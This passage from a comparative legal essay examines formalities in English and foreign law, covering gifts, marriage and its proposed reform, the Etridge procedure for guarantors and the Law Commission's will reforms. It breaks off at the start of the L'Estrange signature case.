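According to Nearly Legal's *The mechanics of proprietary estoppel*, the standard way to reconcile *Cobbe* with *Thorner v Major* (2009) is to say that commercial parties should know better. In *Thorner*, a man who had worked for decades on his cousin's Somerset farm won it on the basis of very indirect assurances. The distinction makes sense, because Cobbe knew about the writing requirement and decided to take the risk, while the claimant in *Thorner* had probably never thought about it. Yaxley is harder to place. He had asked for a document and gone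 ahead without one, so he must have suspected that a document mattered, even if he didn't know that he had no contract without it.

When courts help people who didn't know about a formality, outcomes become hard to predict. More than a decade after *Cobbe*, Snowden (2021) still had to consider in *Howe v Gossop* how estoppel fits with section 2.

### Promising a gift and handing it over

If an uncle promises his niece £100 and expects nothing in return, there is no consideration, so an English court will enforce the promise only if he made it by deed. Under section 518 of the *German Civil Code*, a notary has to record the promise. He can hand her £100 without any document in either country.

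The main reason is that a person gives up nothing at the moment of promising. *Gifts, Bargains, and Form* (Baron, 1989) quotes an 1846 Texas court on parents who, in playful, angry or excited moments, loosely declare that they have given property to one of their children. A parent who hands over a horse loses it at once, and so is likely to be aware of the loss. Handing it over also leaves some evidence, because the child now has the horse and the neighbours may have seen it go.

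Delivery is weaker evidence of a gift than it looks, because it shows only that a thing changed hands, and somebody still has to explain why. A nurse who has a dead patient's watch may have been given it, or may have borrowed or stolen it. American judges worried about this and wrote of the "rapacity of unscrupulous attendants".

Baron doubts that anyone adopted the delivery rule for these reasons. The English courts settled it only in 1890, in *Cochrane v Moore*, a case about a quarter share in a racehorse. Two of the three judges relied entirely on history, tracing the rule to medieval ideas about possession under which property could not pass without physical transfer. The third, Lord Esher, said that delivery was part of what a gift is, not merely evidence of one. None of them mentioned caution or proof, which later writers supplied as justifications. As Baron acknowledges, the rule may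 serve these functions anyway, so her history weakens the claim that somebody designed it well without showing that it works badly.

Under German law, keeping an informal promise of a gift cures the promise's lack of form. If the uncle pays the £100 without ever having gone to a notary, he can't later demand it back on the ground that his promise was void. The notary would have made him consider whether he really wanted to part with the money, and his payment is fairly convincing evidence that he wanted to.

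Performance can also cure an informal contract for land. Section 311b, as reproduced in Cross Channel Lawyers' *Careful with M&A asset deals in Germany*, makes a contract that no notary recorded valid "with all its contents" once the parties have declared the transfer and the Land Register shows it. The parties still need a notary, because the declaration of transfer has its own formality. In the textbook example, a buyer and seller tell the notary a lower price than they agreed, to save tax. No notarised document records the real price, but the buyer owes it once the register shows the change of ownership. Until then, either of them can back out. The rule would not help a German builder in Yaxley's position, because his work on the flats would not have put him on the register.

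Baron mainly criticizes the contrast between gifts and bargains that underlies these rules. In the traditional account, gifts are one-sided acts of kindness within families, and bargains are self-interested exchanges in a market. On this view, courts should enforce bargains with few formalities because bargains create wealth, but should spend time on a promised gift only if its form makes the case easy, since gifts only move wealth around. The law would then require more form for gifts partly because they matter less, which is the opposite of scaling form to the stakes.

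Baron thinks the account of human nature behind this is backwards. "We are to be suspected when we give, relied on when we trade", she writes, although most people trust their relatives more than traders. She also cites research in anthropology, sociology and psychology that describes gifts as exchanges too. The giver may get status, gratitude or the recipient's sense of obligation in return, but courts don't count these.

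A partial answer to the first objection is that the law can require a deed because a giver's words were unclear, without suspecting him of anything. The second is harder to answer, because English law makes enforceability depend on such a small difference. After *Thomas v Thomas*, a father who promises his daughter his car has made an enforceable bargain if the promise is for £1, but not if it is for nothing. Neither the value of the car nor how seriously they meant it can explain that difference.

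### Marriage and the people outside the room

Before a civil wedding in England or Wales, each partner gives notice in person in the registration district where he or she has lived for at least seven days. The register office displays the notices publicly while the couple wait, normally for 28 days. They then declare their consent in front of two witnesses and, if the wedding is at a hotel or another approved venue, two officials. An official enters the marriage in a public register.

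Most religious weddings must take place in a registered place of worship with an authorised person or a registrar present. Anglican couples can use banns, where a priest announces the wedding in church beforehand, instead of civil notice. Jewish and Quaker weddings can take place anywhere. The Ministry of Justice's *Tying the Knot* (2026) notes that the law still rests mainly on legislation from 1836.

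The ceremony serves all three of Fuller's functions. It makes it hard to marry by accident, the register supplies proof, and the declarations distinguish being married from living together. Notice also tells other people about the wedding, a function Fuller's list leaves out. Someone who knows that the groom already has a wife, or that the bride's family is forcing her, can object only if they hear of the wedding in time. Marriage also affects people who take no part in it. For example, it normally revokes an earlier will, so even a sincere and well-documented wedding can deprive someone of an inheritance.

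Publicity can fail even when everyone has followed the rules, because a notice in a register office helps only if someone who cares about the bride reads it. Joan Blass, who had been diagnosed with vascular dementia, married a man 24 years younger in a register office in October 2015 without her family's knowledge. She died five months later, aged 91. Her marriage had the required form and was easy to prove. Mondaq's *Predatory Marriage And The Case For Reform* describes her case and notes that registrars aren't always trained to recognise dementia or coercion.

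The same formalities exclude many couples who mean to marry. A Muslim couple may hold a nikah, the Islamic marriage ceremony, at home or in an unregistered mosque and live as husband and wife for twenty years. In *Attorney General v Akhter and Khan*, the Court of Appeal called such a wedding a "non-qualifying ceremony". These couples cannot ask a court to divide their property, though even the partners to a void marriage can. The Ministry cites a 2014 study of 50 Muslim women, of whom 41 had only a religious marriage, and 23 of those 41 didn't know that they lacked legal rights. The sample is too small to show how common this is nationally, but it does show that people can miss a formality even at an event they plan as carefully as a wedding.

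Sometimes only one partner is mistaken. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Family Law Reform* (2026) describes people who know that the ceremony has no legal effect and let their partner keep believing that it does. This is much like Kennedy's worst case, except that here the mistaken partner may lose a home and a pension. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reforms for England and Wales, says that this loss falls particularly on women and on any children of the relationship.

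The Law Commission's *Celebrating Marriage* (2022) recommended a new system, and in October 2025 the Government announced that it would modernise the law. It consulted on detailed proposals from 16 July to 24 September 2026 and plans to legislate when parliamentary time allows. Until the law changes, couples have to follow the current rules.

The main proposal is to regulate the person who conducts the wedding rather than the building. Humanist and independent officiants could conduct legally binding weddings in any safe and dignified place. The proposal would abolish the seven-day residence rule and the compulsory venue licence, which costs venues about £1,900 on average. In some religious and humanist ceremonies, couples could show their consent through a ritual and not only in words. Russell Sandberg, a law professor at Cardiff, supports the change of approach but, in *Consultation Response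 to 'Tying the Knot'*, asks the Government to recast its rules on how couples express consent.

Other formalities would become stricter. Couples would start their notice online but then attend an interview in person, and the consultation asks whether registrars should have to ask set questions about forced, predatory and sham marriage. A worried relative could record an objection before anyone had given notice. The Government would publish notices online, where a family like Joan Blass's would be more likely to find them. A violent former partner might also find them, so the Ministry of Justice plans to exempt people whom publication could harm. The proposals drop requirements that mostly cost money and add some that might detect pressure. That seems a sensible exchange, though nobody yet knows how many coerced marriages a registrar's questions would uncover.

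### What value does not explain

Value does matter for the smallest transactions. Section 2 of the 1989 Act exempts contracts for short leases, broadly those of up to three years at a market rent. But it also exempts contracts made at a public auction, so a bidder can commit herself to buying a £1 million house without signing anything, while a private sale of the same house would need a signed document. An auction has published terms, an auctioneer and witnesses, and everybody there knows that the fall of the hammer makes the sale binding. It is more doubtful that bidding makes people careful. The exemption therefore makes sense if formalities are mainly meant to provide proof and a clear signal, but much less sense if they are meant to make people more cautious as the price rises.

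Shares are a harder case for the stakes theory. English law generally enforces an oral agreement to sell them, whatever they are worth. Suppose a company owns nothing except a £12 million block of flats. The company cannot make a binding oral contract to sell the flats, but its only shareholder can make one to sell all the shares, even though the buyer ends up in control of the same flats for about the same money.

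One explanation is that people make some kinds of deal far more often than others. A family may buy two or three houses in a lifetime, so a slow procedure takes up little time per year and is unusual enough to get their attention. A fund manager who had to visit a notary for every trade would soon stop listening. She also needs the notary less, since she has traded before and her broker and the exchange already keep records. If she regrets buying listed shares, she can usually sell them within minutes, perhaps at a loss, whereas reversing a house purchase takes months and may mean paying tax and fees twice.

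German law requires a notary for the sale of even a small stake in a private limited company (GmbH), but not for the sale of a far more valuable holding in a listed company. Lawyers usually explain this partly by the legislature's wish to stop people from trading GmbH shares casually. If so, the burden is deliberate, as Kennedy suspected of some other formalities.

The law can also require more formality when someone may be under pressure to sign. A prenuptial agreement may be worth less than a house, but the Government has proposed more safeguards for it than section 2 requires for a house sale. Legal 500's *Could Prenups Become Legally Binding In England And Wales?* (2026) lists them. To make the agreement binding, the couple would need a deed, independent legal advice for each of them and an exchange of financial information, and they could not sign during the 28 days before the wedding.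 So close to the wedding, someone who dislikes the terms may feel that it is too late to refuse.

These considerations call for different kinds of form, not just more or less of it. If the worry is that people will forget or deny what they said, a document is enough. If one person may be pressuring another, somebody independent needs to talk to each of them, preferably alone, and another signature would add little. Third parties need a notice or a register that they can find. Even if the law required a notary, a seal and ten witnesses for the couple's prenup, a bank deciding whether to lend to the husband would still not know that it existed.

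## Protecting people who guarantee another's debt

A guarantee is a promise to pay someone else's debt if that person doesn't. Suppose a bank will lend £100,000 to a man's printing business only if his wife guarantees the loan and mortgages her half of their house to back the guarantee. She pays nothing when she signs, and she will never have to pay if the business does well. But if it fails four years later, she may lose her home to repay a loan that went to the business.

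A wife who guarantees her husband's loan loses nothing when she signs and usually expects that she never will. If she refuses, he is immediately left without the loan and knows why. Lovric and Millbank (2003), in *Darling, please sign this form*, surveyed guarantors in New South Wales. Many had misgivings from the start but signed anyway, and a significant proportion said they didn't want to damage their relationship with the borrower by refusing.

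The debt can also grow after the guarantor signs. Under an "all moneys" clause, she is liable for whatever the borrower owes the bank, including loans he takes out later. In the same survey, 27% of guarantors learned only after the loan had gone wrong that the mortgage on their home contained such a clause.

### Putting the guarantee in writing

England still requires a signed document for a guarantee, which is why Actionstrength lost. That rule gives the printer's wife little protection, because a bank will have a document ready for her to sign.

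Section 766 of the German Civil Code also requires the guarantor to give the promise in writing, and an electronic document is not enough. If she pays the debt anyway, the guarantee becomes valid, just as an informal promise of a gift becomes valid once the gift is made. Section 350 of the German Commercial Code exempts merchants who give guarantees in the course of business, presumably because they understand guarantees and give them so often that they need to do it quickly. An oral guarantee can therefore bind a German building company in a case where an English one could escape it.

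French law requires the guarantor to write more of the guarantee herself. Under article 2297 of the French Civil Code, an individual must personally write that she undertakes, as guarantor, to pay the creditor what the debtor owes if the debtor defaults. She must also state a maximum sum in both words and figures, and if the two differ, the amount in words prevails. Without this statement, the guarantee is void. Unlike the German rule, the French rule makes no exception for people in business, so a company director who guarantees his company's overdraft must also write the statement.

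Someone who has to write out "one hundred thousand euros" is unlikely to think she is signing a receipt, so the French rule probably does more than a signature to make people notice what they are promising and how much it could cost them. But a husband can stand beside his wife while she writes, and neither country's writing rule gives her a chance to talk to anyone without him.

### The procedure in *Etridge*

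English judges dealt with pressure from husbands through the doctrine of *undue influence*, which lets a person set aside a transaction if someone obtained her consent by improper means. The doctrine covers threats, and also cases where a husband who runs the family's finances and has his wife's trust puts his own interests before hers.

When someone is pressured or misled into guaranteeing another's debt, the bank has usually done nothing wrong and doesn't know about it. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, the House of Lords decided that a bank could still lose its guarantee if it ought to have known of the risk and took no reasonable steps to reduce it. Years of litigation followed over which steps were reasonable. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. In seven of them, a bank sought possession of a family home and the wife said she had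 signed under her husband's undue influence. Four of the seven wives won their appeals, although Mrs Etridge did not.

Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, set a simple rule that a bank must act whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, whatever it knows about their marriage. The same applies to husbands who guarantee their wives' debts and, if the bank knows about the relationship, to unmarried partners. The rule also applies when the borrower is a company in which both partners hold shares, even if the wife is a director, because shareholdings and job titles are a poor guide to who runs a family company. The rule does not cover a joint loan unless the bank knows the money is for the husband's purposes.

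Lawyers say that such a bank is "put on inquiry", but Lord Nicholls admitted that this was a misnomer. The bank doesn't have to find out whether the husband has misled or bullied his wife. It has to follow a procedure that makes this less likely to succeed:

1. The bank contacts the wife directly. It tells her that it wants a solicitor to confirm in writing that he has explained the documents to her, and that the purpose is to stop her from later disputing that they bind her. She chooses the solicitor, who can be the one already acting for her husband.
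2. The bank sends the solicitor the financial details, such as what the husband owes, why he wants more money and on what terms. If he won't consent to this, the loan can't go ahead. A bank that suspects he has misled his wife must tell the solicitor why.
3. The solicitor meets the wife in person, without her husband, and explains the guarantee in non-technical language.
4. If she agrees, the solicitor sends the bank the written confirmation.

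At the meeting, the solicitor must tell the wife that she could lose her home and go bankrupt. He must explain how much she could owe, and that the bank might increase the loan or change its terms without asking her. They should discuss her own means and whether the couple have other assets that could repay the debt. He must make clear that the decision is hers alone, and ask whether she wants him to negotiate, for example for a lower limit on her liability. If he thinks the guarantee is a bad idea, he should tell her why, but he can't veto it. He should refuse to act only if it is "glaringly obvious that the wife is being grievously wronged".

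Lord Nicholls said that the solicitor's task "is not a formality", meaning that the solicitor should take it seriously. But for the bank, the procedure works much like a legal formality, because the bank's security is normally safe if it follows the procedure and may be lost if it doesn't. Omitting the procedure is less serious than omitting the handwritten statement in France, since an English wife must still prove that her husband wronged her before she can have the security set aside.

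### Loans that are partly joint

*Etridge* left open what a bank should do when a couple borrow together but part of the money will pay one partner's debts. The UK Supreme Court answered this in *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025). Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable, owned her home outright and had substantial savings when she began a relationship with a Mr Bishop in 2011. He persuaded her to exchange the home and savings for a property he was building. In 2013 the couple remortgaged that property for £384,000.

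Mr Bishop told the bank that the loan would pay off an existing mortgage and buy another property for them to let. The bank also required him to pay off his £25,000 car loan and £14,500 credit card debt. The relationship ended, the couple fell into arrears, and in 2021 the bank sued for possession. The trial judge found that Ms Waller-Edwards had agreed to the remortgage under Mr Bishop's undue influence. She still lost at trial and in two appeals because the judges saw the loan as joint borrowing, for which the bank did not have to follow the *Etridge* procedure.

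The Court of Appeal looked at the loan as a whole and asked, as a matter of "fact and degree", whether it was for the couple's joint purposes or for his. Under that test, his £39,500 of debts, about a tenth of the loan, were not enough to make it a loan for his purposes. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the test and held that a bank must follow the procedure if more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan will, on the face of it, pay one borrower's own debts.

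Lady Simler's main reason was that a bank either has to follow the procedure or doesn't, with no lighter version for moderately risky loans, so the trigger should be equally definite. She also reasoned that borrowing jointly for a second property doesn't make taking on a partner's credit card debt any safer. A bank can see from the application whose debts the loan will pay, but usually not who will benefit from the money. She added that banks can follow the procedure simply and cheaply. The law firm Linklaters, in *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol*, expects the decision to increase the burden on retail banks because they will have to examine more applications at the outset.

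The rule is clear partly because it does not depend on how the money is actually spent. Mr Bishop used the loan to pay his former wife a divorce settlement and to clear the existing mortgage. Ms Waller-Edwards won because the bank's paperwork listed the car loan and the credit card. If he had concealed those debts and described the whole loan as money for a second property, the bank would have had no duty to make sure she took advice, even if he had treated her exactly the same way.

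Lenders can also present a guarantee as a joint loan. Lovric and Millbank found a trend in New South Wales towards naming the guarantor as a borrower or co-borrower to disguise the guarantee and avoid regulation. The English decision makes this harder when the paperwork shows whose debts the loan will repay, but it doesn't protect a wife who co-signs a new loan that her husband has falsely described as being for both of them.

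### Whom the advice protects

The wives in *Etridge* argued that legal advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade, and that the banks knew it. Lord Nicholls did not go that far, but he called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases. That was part of the reason he listed what solicitors must explain.

*Commerce over care* (Rowan, 2025) examined what solicitors did with that guidance. Rowan interviewed 22 solicitors in 2018, mostly around Birmingham, and all but one specialised in commercial work. Asked what they covered with a guarantor, 17 said they went through a checklist from the lender. Fifteen insisted that it was not their job to judge whether the client should go ahead, and only two had ever advised a client not to.

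One solicitor described a wife who seemed keen in front of her husband but, once alone, asked many questions about what could go wrong. He signed the confirmation because she hadn't said she didn't want to proceed. He also said he would reassure husbands beforehand that he wasn't going to talk their wives out of it. Rowan asked 12 of the solicitors to imagine that a colleague had seen a client, visibly upset, leave the building with her husband after signing. One suggested that she might have hay fever, and seven said they would probably send the bank its confirmation without contacting her first.

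Rowan concludes that the advice gives women little meaningful help and benefits lenders. The sample is small, and the solicitors were describing their own practice, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are. The checklists are also weaker evidence than she suggests. Lord Nicholls had set out a list himself, and a solicitor who follows a good one may explain more than one who relies on memory. The 15 who wouldn't judge the transaction are harder to defend, because Lord Nicholls had said that a solicitor who thinks the transaction is a bad one should advise the client accordingly.

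Guarantors' own accounts come mostly from places or periods without the *Etridge* procedure. In the New South Wales survey, only 14% had received legal advice before signing, and 47% signed with the borrower present. Some signed in places such as a garage, a hospital and a greengrocer's near the bank. Most of those who got advice thought it inadequate, and it rarely had a significant effect on their decision. Lovric and Millbank also report an earlier British study in which Belinda Fehlberg interviewed 22 guarantors and found that only four knew anything about the finances of the business they were guaranteeing.

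The *Etridge* procedure should help with some of this. The wife meets the solicitor without her husband, and the solicitor has specific figures from the bank to explain. But nobody has shown that such advice reduces the number of people who lose their homes. Lovric and Millbank couldn't find out how often lenders call on guarantees, because the lenders were unable or unwilling to tell them.

Legal advice also does little to protect a guarantor who is under pressure. If a wife thinks she is guaranteeing £10,000 when the figure is £100,000, a competent solicitor can correct her mistake in ten minutes. But a wife who understands everything and is afraid of her husband may agree with every warning and still sign because she has to go home with him. The bank receives the same written confirmation in both cases.

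Lord Nicholls accepted that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence. Pursuit's *When families and money don't mix* reports that the High Court of Australia went further in *Thorne v Kennedy*, saying that a person's decision to ignore her solicitor's good advice may itself be evidence of undue influence. In England, however, the bank can normally rely on the solicitor's confirmation even when the wife went ahead against his advice.

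The bank can usually rely on the solicitor's confirmation that he advised the wife, even if his advice was bad. The House of Lords held that a solicitor who explains the documents at the bank's request acts for the wife alone, rejecting the wives' argument that he works for the bank and that the bank should therefore be responsible for his mistakes. Unless the bank knows, or ought to realise, that he didn't advise her properly, her remedy is to sue him for negligence. The Law Gazette's *Family law* points out that this lets the lender shift its loss to the solicitor.

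That remedy may not be worth much. A wife who sues her solicitor needs money and evidence, and even if she wins, the bank can still take the house. In the eighth *Etridge* appeal, a wife sought damages from her solicitors and lost in the House of Lords. Lovric and Millbank found very few claims against lawyers in the Australian cases they studied, and none in which a court made a lawyer pay for a guarantor's loss.

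### Keeping homes usable as security

Lord Nicholls replied to such criticism that couples need to be able to borrow against their homes. In 2001 more than two-thirds of British householders owned their home, and for most couples who did, it was their most valuable asset. Firms with fewer than ten employees made up about 95% of businesses and provided nearly a third of jobs, and banks were by far their most important source of outside capital. If a wife's signature were less binding than other people's, banks would not lend on a jointly owned house. This would hurt wives as well as husbands, since many wives live on the income from the business and want it to get the loan.

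He also considered requiring solicitors to certify that the wife was acting freely. They would have had to question every wife about her marriage, which he thought many would find outrageous, and even then they would often have been unable to tell. The husband would have paid for this, although he had probably done nothing wrong.

These are good reasons to give banks a fixed procedure they can rely on. They don't show that this procedure strikes the right balance, because a bank could be just as certain of its position under a stricter one, such as a rule requiring a solicitor who has never acted for the husband. Lord Nicholls thought that the extra cost outweighed the benefit, and that some wives would prefer a family solicitor they knew. He may have been right about most couples, but the wives with the most to fear from their husbands probably have the greatest need for a different solicitor.

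A cap on liability would be much less burdensome. A French guarantor has to write down the most she can owe, and the bank still knows exactly what security it has. In England, a solicitor can offer to negotiate a lower limit, so a wife may get one only if she asks for it and the bank agrees.

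## Wills that fail for want of form

A will takes effect only when its maker, the *testator*, dies, so she can't tell the court what she thought she was signing, as a wife who disputes a guarantee can. The people who can still testify are mostly relatives, friends and carers, and many of them stand to gain or lose by what they say.

A testator also cannot correct a mistake when her will is carried out, because she is dead by then, whereas an uncle who informally promised money can still hand it over. If the will is invalid, an earlier one may apply. If there is none, the estate passes under the *intestacy* rules, which divide it among relatives in a fixed order. In England and Wales, an unmarried partner gets nothing under these rules, even if the invalid will named them as the only heir.

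### Signing and witnessing

Section 9 of the *Wills Act 1837*, which still governs wills in England and Wales, sets out what has to happen:

1. The will must be in writing.
2. The testator signs it, or someone else signs for her in her presence and at her direction. It must appear that she intended the signature to give effect to the will.
3. She signs, or acknowledges a signature she made earlier, in front of at least two witnesses who are present at the same time.
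4. Each witness signs, or acknowledges his own signature, in her presence. The other witness doesn't have to be there for this.

The witnesses need not read the will or know what it says, since they vouch only for the signature.

Suppose a woman signs her will in front of one neighbour, who signs as a witness and goes home. An hour later she shows her signature to a second neighbour, who also signs. Both neighbours could swear that the signature is hers, but the will is invalid because they were never present at the same time.

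During the Covid-19 pandemic, the law temporarily allowed witnesses to watch the signing of a will by video. That permission expired on 31 January 2024. *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026), by the London law firm Macfarlanes, warns that some people may not know this and may still be using video, which would make their wills invalid.

Fuller's functions all apply to wills. The signature and witnesses supply proof, and the ceremony of signing encourages the testator to take the document seriously. It also distinguishes a will from a draft, which matters because people talk and write about their wills for years. A letter telling a nephew that he will get the cottage could be a decision, a plan or an attempt to encourage him to keep visiting.

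In 1941, the same year as Fuller's article, the American scholars Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson wrote that will formalities have a *protective function*, which is to guard the testator against fraud and pressure when she makes the will. A son will find it harder to bully his dying mother into signing if two people with nothing to gain are at the bedside. English law helps keep witnesses disinterested by cancelling any gift in the will to a witness or a witness's spouse.

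Witnessing gives a testator little protection against undue influence. The witnesses see the signature, but not the months a son may have spent telling his mother that her daughter had forgotten her. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) points out that undue influence often happens in private and often comes from someone close to the testator. A testator doesn't have to meet privately with someone independent, as a wife guaranteeing her husband's loan does. The Commission recommends extending the ban on gifts to witnesses so that it also covers their cohabitants, but its main proposal on undue influence concerns evidence rather than form. At present, anyone who challenges a will for undue influence has to prove it, which is difficult once the testator is dead. Under the proposal, a court could infer undue influence if there were reasonable grounds to suspect it.

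### The Rawlings wills

In 1999 Alfred and Maureen Rawlings, an English married couple, decided to leave everything to each other and then to Terry Marley, an unrelated man they treated as a son. Their solicitor prepared two almost identical wills and accidentally gave each of them the other's, which they signed in front of witnesses. Nobody noticed until Alfred died in 2006, three years after his wife. The will he had signed was written as Maureen's, and the couple's two sons, whom both wills left out, stood to inherit if he had no valid will.

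There was no real doubt about what Alfred wanted, and he had gone through the whole ceremony, but Marley still lost in two courts before the UK Supreme Court decided in his favour in 2014. According to Solicitors Journal's *Law reform body proposes giving courts 'dispensing powers' in will disputes*, the court treated the swap as a clerical error, which judges can correct under the Administration of Justice Act 1982. This correction, called *rectification*, gave Alfred the will he had meant to sign.

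Rectification changes the wording of a will and can't supply a missing witness, so it would not help the woman with the two neighbours. A judge can correct wording that resulted from a slip or from the drafter misunderstanding what the testator asked for. But if the drafter deliberately chose a phrase without realising what it meant in law, the judge can't change it. The Law Commission thinks this makes the outcome depend on the drafter's state of mind rather than the testator's intentions, and recommends that judges be able to correct such errors too.

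### Substantial compliance and dispensing powers

In a report on wills that don't comply with the formalities, the Alberta Law Reform Institute lists three remedies: relaxing the formalities, accepting "substantial compliance" with them, and letting courts dispense with them.

The British Parliament has tried relaxing the formal requirements for wills. The *Wills Act 1837* as first enacted required the testator to sign "at the Foot or End" of the will. The current version doesn't specify where the signature must go, so a will signed at the top can be valid. This removes one reason wills fail, but legislators who rely on this method have to anticipate each mistake they want to excuse.

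The American legal scholar John Langbein proposed a more general solution in 1975. Under his doctrine of *substantial compliance*, a court would uphold a defective will if it expressed what the testator wanted and came close enough to the required form to serve its purposes. Queensland adopted a version in 1981.

South Australia had already chosen a *dispensing power* in 1975. Its courts could accept a document as a will, despite any defect in signing or witnessing, if there was "no reasonable doubt" that the dead person intended it to be one. That test is close to the standard for a criminal conviction.

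Two Australian states had therefore put the two ideas into practice within a few years of each other. Langbein's *Excusing Harmless Errors in the Execution of Wills* (1987) compared how the courts had applied each statute. The Queensland judges read "substantial" strictly. They measured how far each will fell short of the rules, and saved very few. Langbein called the Queensland measure a flop, although it was based on his own proposal.

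The South Australian judges focused on what the testator intended. In *Re Graham*, the first reported case, a woman had not signed in front of her witnesses, but other evidence satisfied the court that she meant the document to be her will. The judge added that the further a document departed from the rules, the harder it would be to convince him. A court could therefore still treat missing formalities as evidence about intent, since a person who never signed a document may not have finished deciding. The statute did require a document of some kind, but witnesses turned out to make what Langbein called "a more modest contribution".

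He called the South Australian reform a "tranquil revolution" and argued that a dispensing power need not produce more lawsuits. It creates disputes about what the testator intended, but it removes those in which everyone knows her intention and a disappointed relative contests the will over a flaw in the witnessing. The high standard of proof probably also discouraged some weak claims.

This is better evidence than most arguments about formalities have, but it comes from two states over a short period. Queensland's judges might have saved more wills under the same statute if they had read it as Langbein hoped. Legislators can still learn from their reluctance, because a test of how closely someone followed the rules can lead judges to count mistakes. In the case of the two neighbours, a court applying that test would have to decide whether two witnesses an hour apart are almost as good as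 two together, while a court with a dispensing power could ask whether the woman meant the paper to be her will.

Langbein switched to a rule of this second kind, which Americans call *harmless error*. The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute for the American states, and the Restatement of Property both adopted it. But Wendel (2017), in *Wills Act Compliance and the Harmless Error Approach*, notes that relatively few states had adopted the rule. He also questions the conventional account that courts always insisted on perfect compliance until Langbein objected.

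### How much error to forgive

The American model rule requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between those of ordinary civil cases and criminal trials. The evidence has to come from outside the witnessed document, and the only person who could correct it is dead. Baron (2016), in *Irresolute Testators, Clear and Convincing Wills Law*, examined how courts had applied the standard and questioned whether they were upholding it. In *Estate of Ehrlich* (2012), for example, a New Jersey court accepted an unsigned copy of a lawyer's will, found in his home. He specialised in wills and had written on the copy that he had posted the original to the man he named as executor. This is reasonable evidence that he had made a will, but nobody could produce a signed version or a witness who remembered it.

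California's approach is narrower: it forgives mistakes in witnessing but still requires a signed document. David Horton, a law professor who studied the Californian rule in practice, calls this "partial harmless error". He argues that keeping some requirements mandatory spares judges the hardest questions about whether someone wanted a document to be her will. This seems right for signatures, since an unsigned page in a drawer could easily be a draft, whereas a signed page with one witness probably isn't. But California will also reject some unsigned documents that their writers considered final.

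Kennedy described the argument for strict form that people take less care if courts forgive their mistakes. This argument is weaker for wills. A merchant whose oral contract fails will get the next one in writing, but a testator never finds out that her will has failed, and the people who lose the money are those she wanted to help. Even where courts can forgive mistakes, people still have a good reason to follow the rules, because a properly witnessed will does not normally need an expensive hearing. Hardly anyone would skip a second witness because a judge might excuse it after such a hearing.

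Solicitors and will-writing companies prepare wills repeatedly, and might become more careless if courts repaired their mistakes. But refusing to repair a will disciplines them only indirectly, by taking an inheritance away from the client's partner. English law already lets a disappointed beneficiary sue a negligent solicitor, which puts the cost on the person who made the mistake.

The burden on families who have to search for documents is a more serious worry. Under strict rules an executor can ignore an unsigned note, but under a broad dispensing power she may have to ask whether it replaced the will. As with the Statute of Frauds, we can't tell from reported cases how often this causes trouble, or how often strict form defeats a genuine will. Langbein and Waggoner also point out in *Curing Execution Errors and Mistaken Terms in Wills* (2010) that forgiving rules help only if the lawyer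 notices and raises the issue.

### The Law Commission's proposals

An English law reform committee rejected a dispensing power in 1980 because it might increase litigation. The Law Commission recommended one in May 2025 as part of a draft Bill to replace the 1837 Act. The Commission thinks the benefits justify some added uncertainty, and says similar powers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand have not led to a disproportionate increase in litigation.

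Today's Wills and Probate's *Dispensing powers and the potential impact on practice* describes the power in clause 10 of the draft Bill. Someone would have to apply to the court for the power to be used. The court could consider any record the testator made, including electronic documents and video or sound recordings. It would have to be satisfied that the record showed her clear and genuine intentions for her property, and that those intentions had not changed when she died.

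That last condition could be difficult to meet. Suppose a man records a video in 2027 saying that his sister should have his flat, and dies in 2035. The video may be excellent evidence of what he wanted in 2027, but the court would have to work out whether he still wanted it eight years later. A valid will would have avoided that question, because a will generally stays in force until the testator revokes it. Proper form therefore gives a decision a lasting effect that an equally clear recording lacks.

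The proposal goes much further than California's rule because it covers unsigned documents, and further than South Australia's original rule because it covers recordings. A more cautious Parliament could begin by excusing witnessing mistakes, which would save the will of the woman with the two neighbours without requiring judges to interpret phone videos.

The Commission also recommends making electronic wills valid on an equal basis to paper ones, provided that people make and store them using a "reliable system". National Law Review's *Defining a "Reliable System"* sets out what the system would have to do:

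- link the testator and the witnesses to their signatures at the time they sign;
- make the authentic will identifiable from copies of it;
- protect the authentic will from unauthorised alteration or destruction.

Paper does some of this without being designed to. There is usually one ink original, and a crossed-out line is visible. A computer file can be copied perfectly and may show no sign of editing. Patterson (2026), in *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, concludes that the Commission has specified infrastructure that does not yet exist. Under the Commission's standard, a typed name or a pasted image of a signature would not be enough, and storing the file on a home computer or in a personal cloud account would not adequately prove which file was the will.

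Many people who hear that electronic wills are legal will presumably type one on a laptop and save it there. Their relatives could then ask a court to accept the file under the dispensing power. The two reforms therefore fit together, but this cheap, convenient kind of electronic will would need a judge's approval.

The government has not decided whether to adopt any of this. It welcomed the Commission's report in a one-page statement on the day of publication. The Lord Chancellor's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) accepted in February that the current law is outdated, but insisted that reform must not compromise existing freedoms or safeguards. National Law Review's *One Year and Counting* (2026) explains that a full response was due by 16 May 2026 and that ministers missed the deadline. Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records the responsible minister,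 Sarah Sackman, telling MPs in June that the Commission's case for ending the rule that marriage revokes a will was "well evidenced", though she did not commit to ending it.

On 29 October 2026, Lord Foster, who chairs the House of Lords justice committee, wrote to Sackman to complain about the delay, noting that people can use electronic documents to amass an estate but not to bequeath one. Sackman replied that work was "actively progressing" and that the ministry would publish its formal response as soon as possible (Rose, 2026, *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*). Macfarlanes expects a working system of electronic wills to be some years away even if the government commits to reform by the end of 2026, partly because ministers would probably consult again before making regulations on what counts as reliable.

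## What a signature proves

The witnesses to a will vouch for the signature and need not know the will's contents. English law does not require even the signer of an ordinary contract to know its contents. Harriet L'Estrange, a café owner, agreed to buy a cigarette machine from visiting salesmen and signed a paper headed "Sales Agreement", which she took for an order form. When the machine did not work properly, she asked for her deposit back, and the sellers claimed the £70 she still owed.

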